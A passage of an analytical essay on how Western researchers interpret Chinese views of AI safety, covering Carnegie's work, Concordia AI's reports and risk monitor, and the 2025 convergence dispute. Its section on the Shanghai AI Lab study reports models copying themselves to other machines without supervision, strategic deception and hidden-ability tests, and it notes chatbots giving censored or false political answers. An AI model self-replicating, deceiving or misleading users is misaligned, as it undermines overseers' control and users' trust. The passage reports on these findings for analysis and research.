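Sheehan acknowledged this, and added that the party's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States. The essay's title goes further than its argument, because "China's views" covers both a group of eminent scientists, whose concern he documents well, and leaders whose concern he could only infer. He also left out the official US-Chinese talks on AI in Geneva that May. Singer and Sheehan later wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese sent a delegation weighted toward diplomats with other priorities, and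 the talks stalled.

Sheehan thought the strongest sign of official concern would be a new institution comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes. A year later, he and Singer reported that months had gone by after the plenum without clear signs of one. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to those institutes, appeared in February 2025. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that it mainly represents China abroad and doesn't test models, so by Sheehan's standard the evidence of official concern was still incomplete.

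### An earlier verdict from LessWrong

Sixteen months before Sheehan's essay, Lao Mein (2023), a LessWrong user in China, told the forum's readers not to get their hopes up about a new Chinese AI guideline, which some people saw as a hint that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, Lao Mein called the guideline a "PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing, and said people there were talking about how bad Baidu's chatbot was compared with ChatGPT.

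Lao Mein's best argument was that rules on a technology at home don't show that a government would accept limits on it abroad. A country can regulate nuclear power stations without wanting to reduce its nuclear weapons. Lao Mein added that Chinese scientists had learned which words Western journals like, so a sentence expressing worry in a paper might mean little. Lao Mein knew of one Chinese group doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for everything out of pocket.

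Several commenters were unconvinced. One complained that the post made factual claims with almost no evidence and no links, and thought domestic nuclear regulation would in fact be some signal about arms control. Another, who had done business in China, thought its many engineer-politicians would respond well to technical arguments about safety. Lao Mein's own anecdotes were less bleak than the post's conclusion. Coworkers who heard about AI risk usually found it interesting, and said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for work on it.

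Lao Mein's post described the guideline as regulation of AI data and training, which fits the CAC's draft rules on generative AI from that month. If those were the rules Lao Mein meant, "PR statement" was wrong, since scholars and companies fought over them and they became binding that summer. Lao Mein also expected the safety field to be no further along in five years, but it grew much faster than that. The warning about treaties still looks sound. In July 2026, Sheehan also wrote that binding, enforceable agreements were probably impossible for now. The two differ mainly over whether Chinese experts' concern matters without a treaty. Sheehan thinks it does, because it can affect how safely China builds its own systems.

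### Growth comes first

Carnegie's later work puts more emphasis on economic growth. In 2025, Scott Singer and Sheehan, who together direct its China AI Initiative, described a cycle in Chinese policy in which leaders loosen control and push growth when they feel behind in technology, then tighten control when they feel strong.

| Period | China's position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with steady growth | Heavy investment, little regulation |
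| 2020 to late 2022 | Confident in its AI and its economy | Crackdown on technology companies, first rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Softer rules, national AI law delayed |
| From early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek, with a weak economy | Unsettled |

Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that the last period is a problem for the theory. Technological confidence and economic strength had previously risen and fallen together, but now they diverged. The cycle is also of limited use to readers interested in frontier AI risk. "Control" has mostly meant control over information and companies, so tighter control wouldn't necessarily bring better tests for dangerous capabilities.

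In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (October 2025), Sheehan and Singer examined the second version of TC260's safety framework, which went further on extreme risks than the first. The new version warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for stopping a system in an emergency. Sheehan and Singer judged that the framework was written mainly for a domestic audience. The CAC had released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN meetings a week later. That makes it better evidence of real concern than a diplomatic text would be.

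The framework isn't binding, however. By then, some standards that followed from its first version had taken effect, including ones on labeling AI-generated content, but nobody had yet turned the passages on loss of control into comparable requirements. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

Some of the fastest-growing fears about AI in Beijing are about jobs rather than loss of control. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes a sharp rise over two years in concern about unemployment, among ordinary people and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. The party is also worried about the public's anxiety. In *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer thinks China may be the first country to face the labor-market effects of such rapid AI adoption.

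Both men nevertheless favor talks. As Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Singer (2026) argued that there would never be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but that 2026 was much better than 2024. In July Sheehan proposed a plan he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information on threats and how to test models. He would share even with an adversary a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. American officials couldn't take a Chinese assurance at face value, but he thinks they could tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side had done serious work on a risk. If Chinese officials only wanted looser chip controls in return, he would walk away.

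This modest form of engagement answers some of the skeptics' objections. Its weakness is that it assumes Americans can tell real understanding from a well-prepared performance. Sheehan admits that even real understanding wouldn't guarantee action.

In November 2026 he returned to Chinese opinion, this time on proposals to slow AI down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that officials pushed back on the idea, while technologists and policy experts, much like those in the United States, were skeptical but did not reject it outright. Once again the experts seemed more open than the government.

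### Who has used the work

Other interpreters and safety organizations have drawn on Carnegie's research. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites Sheehan's "world of ideas" as its reason for studying scientists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, cites Carnegie's paper on China's safety association in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI's list is selective by design. According to the Carnegie paper, the government also probably supports the association mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

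Journalists have used Sheehan similarly. Before the May 2026 summit, Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* relied on him for the view that China might be ready to discuss AI risks. A September column by Catherine Thorbecke, reposted by Jewish World Review, quoted his warning that, without information, each side will assume the other is racing recklessly.

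There is less evidence of a direct effect on AI companies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cited Sheehan and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as examples of a growing Western belief that Chinese views on safety are converging with Western ones, but their agreement hardly shows that one influenced the other. The clearest link to a government is in California. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Singer was lead writer of a report on frontier AI policy that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. But that role drew on his general expertise and doesn't show that the state adopted Carnegie's reading of China.

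### Money and access

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that launched CSET, has also funded Carnegie's work on this subject. It recommended $597,717 in March 2022 for a two-year project on international AI governance led by Sheehan, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)* records another $443,732 over two years from April 2025. Both grants belong to the foundation's program on risks from advanced AI, so the funder already shared the concern about catastrophe that the research found among Chinese experts.

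That is a reason for caution, but the record doesn't suggest that the funding determined the findings. The papers Sheehan published during the first grant are about news apps, couriers and face swaps, with little on catastrophic risk. The work since the second grant includes some of Carnegie's clearest statements that Beijing puts growth first.

Access to Chinese experts may matter more. Sheehan interviewed people who advised on the regulations, and the paper on the safety association drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. One stated aim of Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* is to bring Chinese and American experts together, and Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues. Through these contacts, the researchers learn things they couldn't get from translations, such as which magazine article led to a clause in a regulation. The contacts also give them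 a stake in continued dialogue and skew their sources toward Chinese experts who want to talk to foreigners. Readers can check Carnegie's quotations from public documents, but they mostly have to take the interviews on trust.

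## Concordia AI: a Beijing organization that reports on Chinese AI safety and also promotes it

Concordia AI belongs to the Chinese expert community that Carnegie's researchers study through interviews. Brian Tse founded and runs the organization, and Kwan Yee Ng oversees its work on international AI safety and governance. Its Chinese name, Anyuan (安远), begins with the same character as *anquan*. In *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, Concordia described itself as a social enterprise, meaning an organization that uses business methods for a social purpose. It said it advises on AI safety, supports the people who work on it in China, and promotes international cooperation.

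Concordia set out to expand China's AI safety field, and many English-language readers also rely on it to learn how big that field is. Jeffrey Ding, Graham Webster and Matt Sheehan have opinions about policy, but none of them had that goal.

### Carrying ideas in both directions

In February 2022 a Concordia analyst told an audience at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative that Chinese researchers and policy advisers were becoming more interested in AI safety. One example was an article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues, apparently the 2021 paper that Sheehan later cited. The article took its summary of approaches to alignment from *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, so some of the Chinese concern that Concordia reported to Western readers had come from Western books.

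Concordia has helped bring those ideas to China. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full day of talks on safety and alignment at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities. Geoffrey Hinton explained why superintelligence might arrive sooner than he used to think. Sam Altman asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment work, and Huang argued that the discussion could not be closed because people know far too little about building safe AI.

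Around that time Lao Mein, the LessWrong user in China, considered Anyuan the only significant AI safety group in the country, and complained that it worked only on building the field. That complaint is out of date, because Concordia now tests AI models as well. Lao Mein also found that China's online AI safety forums consisted mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, who repeated or translated Western concepts.

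For English readers, Concordia set up a website of translated writings by Chinese thinkers in 2023, led the translation of the scholars' model law for DigiChina and started its newsletter. It also publishes annual reports, *State of AI Safety in China*.

Most of its foreign partners work in AI safety. In November 2025 it organized a meetup in Singapore with FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that studies how easily people can break models' safeguards. The meetup ran alongside an effective altruism conference. Concordia also held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity in Singapore with a research center from the University of California, Berkeley. Tse co-authored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led paper. These contacts show Concordia what Western safety researchers want to find out about China, and probably influence what it looks for.

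Concordia has disclosed less about its funding. Its first newsletter states that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it, but does not name its funders. Chinese donors probably provide little money for this kind of work. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote in ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Foreign nonprofits that want to finance activities in China must register an office there or go through a Chinese partner's bank account. Outsiders can look up the grants to CSET and Carnegie and consider what the donors wanted, but Concordia's statement does not include enough information to do the same.

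### Background, content, implications

Most items in the newsletter have three parts. The first issue's item on the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, in July 2023, is typical. Under "background", Concordia introduced the two Chinese speakers, Ambassador Zhang Jun and Zeng Yi, a scientist who advises the science ministry. It then summarized their remarks. Zhang wanted humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments", and he accused an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony. Zeng warned that AI might cause human extinction.

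Concordia interpreted the speeches only under "implications." It took Zhang's remarks on human control as a sign that the government was aware of and concerned about extreme risks, but added that nobody yet knew whether China, or any other government, would act. A skeptic can accept the summary but reject the interpretation, concluding that Zhang was simply doing his job as a diplomat.

A drawback of the format is that the newsletter's stated focus is extreme risk, so in the "implications" Concordia often looks for it in documents that are mainly about something else. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from 2026, covered a report that proposed eight new standards for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The report dealt mostly with leaked data, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next.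 Concordia also noticed measures to limit agents' autonomy and to let people intervene, which it described as "suggesting some concern" about loss of human control. That interpretation is reasonable, but a hurried reader may remember it and forget what the report was mostly about.

Concordia often distinguishes the views of experts from those of political leaders. In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC runs, released a report that described AI as a possible threat to human survival and proposed ways to halt dangerous experiments across borders. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. In *AI Safety in China #24*, Concordia said the report might influence the CAC, but noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. It concluded that experts, not political leaders, were still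 driving the discussion of frontier risk there.

### The annual reports

Concordia published the first *State of AI Safety in China* in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Much of it would have disappointed readers who favored engagement with China on AI safety. Local governments in China's three biggest AI hubs had issued policies on AGI or large models, but mainly to speed up development. Several industry associations had started safety projects, mostly on content and data security. Most of the evidence of concern about frontier risk came from experts, who had discussed red lines and minimum spending on safety, and from unofficial drafts of an AI law.

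The second edition of Concordia AI's report, from spring 2024, ran to 107 slides and was more upbeat than the first. Concordia judged that Chinese technical research had become substantially better and more relevant to frontier safety. It pointed to work on making language models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on testing models for power-seeking and self-awareness. The report also covered diplomacy, including China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration and its joint statement with France on AI.

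The 2025 edition had more official activity to describe, including Xi's Politburo session on AI and a burst of new national standards. Tse cited both that year in an op-ed for American readers. The 2026 edition, released on July 14 with an interactive website, identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in 2024. Twenty of the 28 were at universities. Shanghai AI Lab alone co-authored about one paper in ten.

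### What the paper counts can show

Concordia's counts of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety seem to give a simple measure of progress:

| Period | Papers per month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before the spring 2024 report | Nearly 15 | Monthly average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Count for the month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Count for the month |

By these figures, output roughly quadrupled in two years. But the first is an average over half a year, while EconoTimes reports the other two as counts for particular months. Researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines, so a single month can be well above or below average. Comparing whole years would be fairer, though deadlines are unlikely to explain a change from 15 to 57.

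Concordia's rule for which papers to include matters more. It counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety, so policy essays are excluded and someone must decide which technical papers qualify. Papers on unlearning and tests for power-seeking clearly do, given the examples in the 2024 report. A paper on jailbreaks might count as frontier safety or as ordinary cybersecurity, and an author who wants to join a fashionable field can describe the same experiment either way. If Chinese researchers now use frontier safety terms more readily, the count will rise faster than the amount of research.

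Concordia also contributes to the literature it tracks. Tse and his colleague Duan Yawen, for instance, worked on a Peking University-led paper about AI deception. One or two papers hardly affect the totals, but an organization that exists partly to support safety research in China has an interest in seeing those totals rise.

Even a consistent count would treat a small variation on an existing test and a new method for controlling models as one paper each. It also wouldn't show whether safety's share of Chinese AI papers had grown, because China's total output of AI papers might have grown just as fast. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* reports a similar problem with Stanford's AI Index, which tracks a broader category called responsible AI. In 2024 the United States had 788 accepted papers in that category and China had 322. China overtook the United States in 2025,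 but the Index noted that this fits China's lead in AI publications generally.

Nor do the papers show what companies do. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the results:

- 31 releases had a published safety result that researchers could match to a particular model.
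- Only nine of those had the result available at or before launch.
- For 813 releases, the researchers found no safety disclosure at all.

Companies may have run tests without publishing the results. But most of the key research groups Concordia lists are at universities, so safety research can grow quickly while developers change little. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's World AI Conference (WAIC), likewise found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation.

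### Tse's op-ed

In 2025 Tse wrote an article for *Time* against the argument that China ignores AI safety, so America can't afford to bother with it. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, called that story wrong and dangerous. Most of his evidence was official:

| Evidence in the op-ed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang, China's top technology official, said at Davos that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. | Whether officials say the same to ministries at home |
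| The national emergency response plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. | Which AI emergencies officials expect |
| Regulators require safety assessments before companies launch generative AI. | How much of an assessment concerns dangerous capabilities |
| Regulators recently removed more than 3,500 noncompliant AI products. | How many were dangerous, and how many lacked paperwork or produced forbidden content |
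| China issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined. | How many of them deal with frontier risk |
| Technical papers on frontier safety more than doubled in a year. | Whether companies use the results |

This evidence clearly shows that China regulates AI, but it is much weaker evidence that Beijing shares Western safety researchers' fears. Concordia's newsletter reported CAICT's observation that foreign safety tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Many of the official measures Tse listed could help ensure that compliance. The China Media Project considers parts of the Chinese state's approach to AI safety unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

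Concordia AI had been more cautious about some of the same material in its newsletter. It wrote that the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", from Xi's Politburo session, suggested heightened concern and might mean that new standards or regulations would come sooner. In the op-ed, Tse used the session to support an unqualified statement that AI safety had become a political priority. The emergency plan and the standards gave him some grounds for the stronger wording, but many *Time* readers will never see the newsletter's qualifications.

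### Loss of control as a "medium-low" priority

In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety, probably the one that ChinAI's readers later chose for translation. A few months after the op-ed, Concordia reported how much priority CAICT gave to loss of control, which was hard to reconcile with the op-ed.

CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority, because the harm is fairly small but the leaks are likely and the technology already exists. It rated loss of control over AGI "medium-low", because it considered the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that risk.

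Much of the disagreement with Western AI safety researchers is therefore about timing. CAICT accepts that losing control could be terrible, and someone who expects AGI within a few years could use the same three criteria and rank that risk first. CAICT had more immediate evidence about cyberattacks. In its tests of coding models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

Concordia put the low ranking among the takeaways at the top of the issue. It also found it surprising that CAICT had left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which the think tank's own president had stressed in public. The same issue described an essay by Zhou Hui, the legal scholar behind the 2023 model law, who wanted the central government to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects. Concordia also noted Zhou's admission that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs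 a comprehensive AI law.

### How the risk monitor works

In late 2025 Concordia launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. According to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it is the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Outsiders can't easily compare or verify the safety assessments developers publish of their own models, and one-off tests by others don't reveal trends. So Concordia wanted repeated measurements in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

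The monitor uses two kinds of score. Capability scores measure how well a model performs tasks that could contribute to harm, such as exploiting software flaws. Safety scores measure how reliably it behaves well, for example by refusing a dangerous request. A Risk Index combines them, so a model's index can rise even if its safeguards hold steady. For example, a new model might refuse as many dangerous chemistry questions as its predecessor but know far more chemistry, so each failure could do more damage.

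In May 2026 Concordia AI published its first-quarter results and announced in the headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while "Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". On July 19 it launched version 2.0 of the platform at its own forum during WAIC. More than 20 experts and policymakers attended the forum, according to Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). In August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

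The version change makes the August figures harder to interpret, because new tests or a new formula can move an index even if the models stay the same. A severalfold rise in the index also doesn't mean a catastrophe has become several times more likely, since the scale is Concordia's own. The May result is easier to use. It concerns the risk Western AI safety readers tend to worry about most, and it points the opposite way from the growing number of papers.

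The monitor covers both American and Chinese models, so its finding of stagnating safety is not specific to China. *Nathan Goes to China*, by the host of the American podcast Cognitive Revolution, uses the monitor's scores for 47 models to compare the two countries. It presents OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the hardest to break, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese models. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic removes most of the gap between the American and Chinese averages.

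The host found the same order in the work of Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, and treated Gleave and Concordia as independent sources on opposite sides of the world. Their measurements may well be independent, but FAR.AI and Concordia had organized the Singapore meetup together.

### Who listens to Concordia

Concordia was invited to the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and has since had access to leading Western AI companies. In October 2026 Tse and Ng visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, where they briefed technical and other staff on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted.

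According to Ng, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia can describe Chinese experts' opinions on the first question, but it can't commit any Chinese company or ministry to an answer. The visitors also discussed how countries might coordinate a slowdown, so OpenAI's employees were hearing about Chinese attitudes from people who had an interest in the subject.

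Concordia has also helped with the main international reference work on AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews research on general-purpose AI, lists Ng and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as contributors. Singer and Munga (2026) described the report on Carnegie's website as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. Two of the organizations that Western readers depend on for information about Chinese policy therefore had a part in a text that governments consult, although the contributor list doesn't show which passages either influenced.

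Others sometimes introduce Concordia's work less cautiously than Concordia presents it. The Carnegie Council published its interview with Ng and Tse in May 2024, a few days before the second annual report. The introduction states that the Chinese government and AI community are "well-aware" of the risks and working on them, and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". A growing number of papers doesn't establish either claim, and the second doesn't follow from the first, since governments that see the same danger can still distrust each other.

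In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tse described a Chinese AI community less concerned with when AGI will arrive or with AI that improves itself, and more interested in practical applications. Webster had observed much the same. This can complicate the case for engagement, because people who rarely think about AGI have less reason to worry about losing control of it.

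### What an organization in Beijing can't say

Concordia's statement of independence covers funding and affiliation. It doesn't address the fact that Chinese authorities can close an organization down, or that Concordia's staff need the goodwill of officials, state laboratories and companies. In 2023 China added language to its charity law stating that charitable work upholds the party's leadership. The law may not apply to Concordia, which is a social enterprise, but it indicates what the authorities expect of civil society.

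As a Beijing organization, Concordia would take a serious risk if it called the party's control of AI a danger in itself or treated surveillance in Xinjiang as an AI safety issue. It is harder for readers to account for private information that Concordia withholds. If an official told its staff that a safety pledge was only for show, they would have good reasons not to publish that, and readers abroad would not know that anything was missing.

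But silence on a subject doesn't prove that Concordia is avoiding it. In its first newsletter, Concordia mentioned that the CAC's draft rules on generative AI dealt with "banned content", but not that this included anything that might subvert state power. The omission could be due to fear or to the newsletter's focus on extreme risks, and readers can't tell which from the text.

Concordia can publish some unwelcome facts. Cognitive Revolution's host was struck that it puts its safety scores on the open internet in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty", even though Chinese models do badly. Concordia hosted a forum at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, where China proposed an organization for global cooperation on AI. But in its *Special Edition* after the conference, Concordia described the proposal's details and timeline as vague, and said it was unclear how China would carry out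 its new action plan for AI governance. The authorities seem to tolerate such criticisms of companies and of slow progress, and the *People's Daily* even covered Concordia's risk monitor.

Concordia's Western audience also creates a bias. Beijing wants to appear responsible, and many foreign safety researchers who work with Concordia hope to find a partner in China, so both have reasons to welcome evidence that China takes AI risk seriously. Concordia is therefore most convincing when it reports something neither wants to hear, such as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control. Its readers need other sources on military AI and domestic surveillance.

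## The 2025 dispute over whether Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging

By mid-2025, several Western writers had told AI safety readers that people in China increasingly shared their worries about frontier AI risk. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had argued this in August 2024, mainly about scientists and party documents. In 2025, his colleague Scott Singer made a similar argument about companies, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made one about safety research. Alex Colville of the China Media Project then responded to all three, arguing that Beijing's idea of AI safety puts political control first.

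### Singer and the December 2024 pledge

On December 24, 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, endorsed a set of "AI Safety Commitments" launched by an industry alliance that works closely with the think tank CAICT. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models with methods such as red-teaming, protect data, secure their hardware and software, allow more outside oversight, and research frontier safety. The promises are unenforceable, but CAICT asked the companies to report on their safety teams and test data by March 15. It also encouraged them to share their methods, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks.

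A month later, Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that mostly Western companies had made in Seoul. In both texts, companies promise to red-team for severe threats, be open about what their models can and can't do, and give people inside the company responsibility for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer saw this as good reason to believe that the Seoul text had inspired the Chinese one. He found "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in the two countries at a time when their governments had agreed on very little.

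Singer also thought the pledge might lead to international commitments or binding rules. Chinese officials often launch a domestic version of an idea, in the party's own language, shortly before they join an international one. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, for instance, came out two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration. The same industry alliance had written a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that prepared the ground for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit in February 2025. By that spring Concordia counted three Chinese signatories, up from one in Seoul.

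Companies that signed the Seoul pledge agreed to set red lines, meaning levels of danger that a model must not cross, and to decide in advance what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese pledge has more on data security and a line on open-source models, but Singer noted that it lacks this focus on red lines. The difference matters a great deal for frontier risk, because a promise to look for dangers is much weaker without a promise to stop when one is found. Singer suggested that Beijing might find red lines too restrictive while it was trying to revive the economy.

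Singer's article is good evidence that Chinese companies had adopted Western procedures on paper, but weaker evidence of what they do in practice. Chinese developers still publish very few safety results. Singer's title is accurate, since it refers only to the companies converging on "promises".

### Clark and the Shanghai study

Clark (2025) wrote in the title of *Import AI 422*, the July 28, 2025 issue of his newsletter, that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". In the item itself, which covers one study by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, he wrote only that there was "some agreement" between Chinese and Western researchers about what to study.

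*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 language models. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek), and the other ten came from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral. The researchers first measured how capable each model was at coding, mathematics and similar tasks, then tested it in seven areas of risk.

For each risk, the lab's method calls for a "red line", which is an intolerable outcome, and a "yellow line", which is an early warning that a model could contribute to that outcome. The researchers placed the lines by considering where people would use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled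 release. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offense | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
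| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model reached a red zone, which for cyber offense meant, among other things, that none could carry out an attack from start to finish. The persuasion results looked worse. In an experiment with about 9,000 people, the more capable models tended to have lower safety scores. For self-replication, the researchers tested whether AI agents on a cluster of computers would copy themselves to other machines without supervision, and Alibaba's Qwen models were the most likely to do so. The researchers also warned that newer models were gradually getting less safe in cyber offense, persuasion and collusion.

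The results date from July 2025 and are weak evidence about today's much stronger models. Some of them were doubtful even then. Clark thought the researchers had designed both deception experiments badly. One was supposed to test whether models lie under pressure, but he thought it mostly measured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The other was supposed to detect models hiding their abilities, but he thought it measured how well they follow instructions.

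Clark was most struck by how familiar the list of risks was. It overlapped almost completely with the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report on when they release a model. But the overlap is partly due to the lab's use of Western work. The lab ran some of its tests with software from Britain's AI Safety Institute, and it copied the setup for the experiment on uncontrolled research from work by Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research. Its method came from a risk framework that it had written with Concordia AI, which exists partly to bring Western ideas about AI safety to China. The study therefore shows that capable Chinese researchers have read the Western literature and think it worth acting on, but not that they arrived at the same fears independently.

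The laboratory's position makes the study more significant than a paper by a few professors would be. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the laboratory as a government-backed institution that mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and does relevant safety work, though safety is not its stated focus. The laboratory published bad results for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which the authorities evidently tolerate. It continued the work with a February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which added harder cyber scenarios and examined how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. The update covered five areas and left out biological and chemical risks and collusion.

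But one laboratory's study can't show what "China" cares about. It doesn't cover what ministries require of companies, or how the party leadership ranks these risks against growth or political stability. Clark himself noticed that the Shanghai researchers had left out tests of whether models follow party doctrine, which many Chinese companies run.

### Colville's answer

Colville's article for the China Media Project appeared within days of Clark's newsletter, just after Beijing announced an action plan for global AI governance. He accepted that scientists and policymakers on both sides were right to talk about catastrophic risks, but argued that Western readers were missing what the Chinese state mainly means by *anquan*.

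Colville wasn't entirely fair to Singer. He quoted the words "strong similarity" as if Singer had applied them to Chinese and international thinking about catastrophic risk, but Singer had used them to compare the pledge with international commitments. Colville also didn't mention Singer's point about red lines, which would have helped his own case. He took only the title from Clark.

His main evidence was a national standard for generative AI, which he attributed to the CAC. The standard had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so he reasoned that the companies knew of it when they signed the pledge that December. He dated its release to March 2025, but CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists an issue date of April 25 and an effective date of November 1.

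The standard's list of 31 *anquan* risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Companies must update their bank of at least 2,000 test questions every month. Colville also examined sample questions, partly written by an important body in the drafting process. In them, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratization as "undermining national unity", and some academic research and public art as possible terrorism.

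He noted that ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had contributed to the standard, as had two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He concluded that the standard was "probably" a fair guide to what the companies meant by safety in the pledge.

Finally, Colville questioned three Chinese chatbots in English. He asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. GLM-4.5 and R1 named no programs and instead described the government's efforts to protect the culture of every ethnic group. Qwen3 listed some programs, along with government initiatives. On another question, GLM-4.5 gave an answer denying that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". Colville reached R1 through an outside provider, which suggests that its answer came from its training and not just from a filter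 on DeepSeek's website. The Shanghai researchers had tested the same version of R1 for deception and self-replication a few weeks earlier.

The test covered only three chatbots and a couple of questions, but the result would surprise nobody who has used these systems. Colville argued that the companies had built in this behavior while also promising to make AI safe, and that Chinese regulators would count the behavior as part of making AI safe.

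### What the standard contains

The text supports much of what Colville wrote about it, and adds some details that he left out. CSET sorts the 31 risks as follows:

| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
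| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy |
| Unmet needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical answers |

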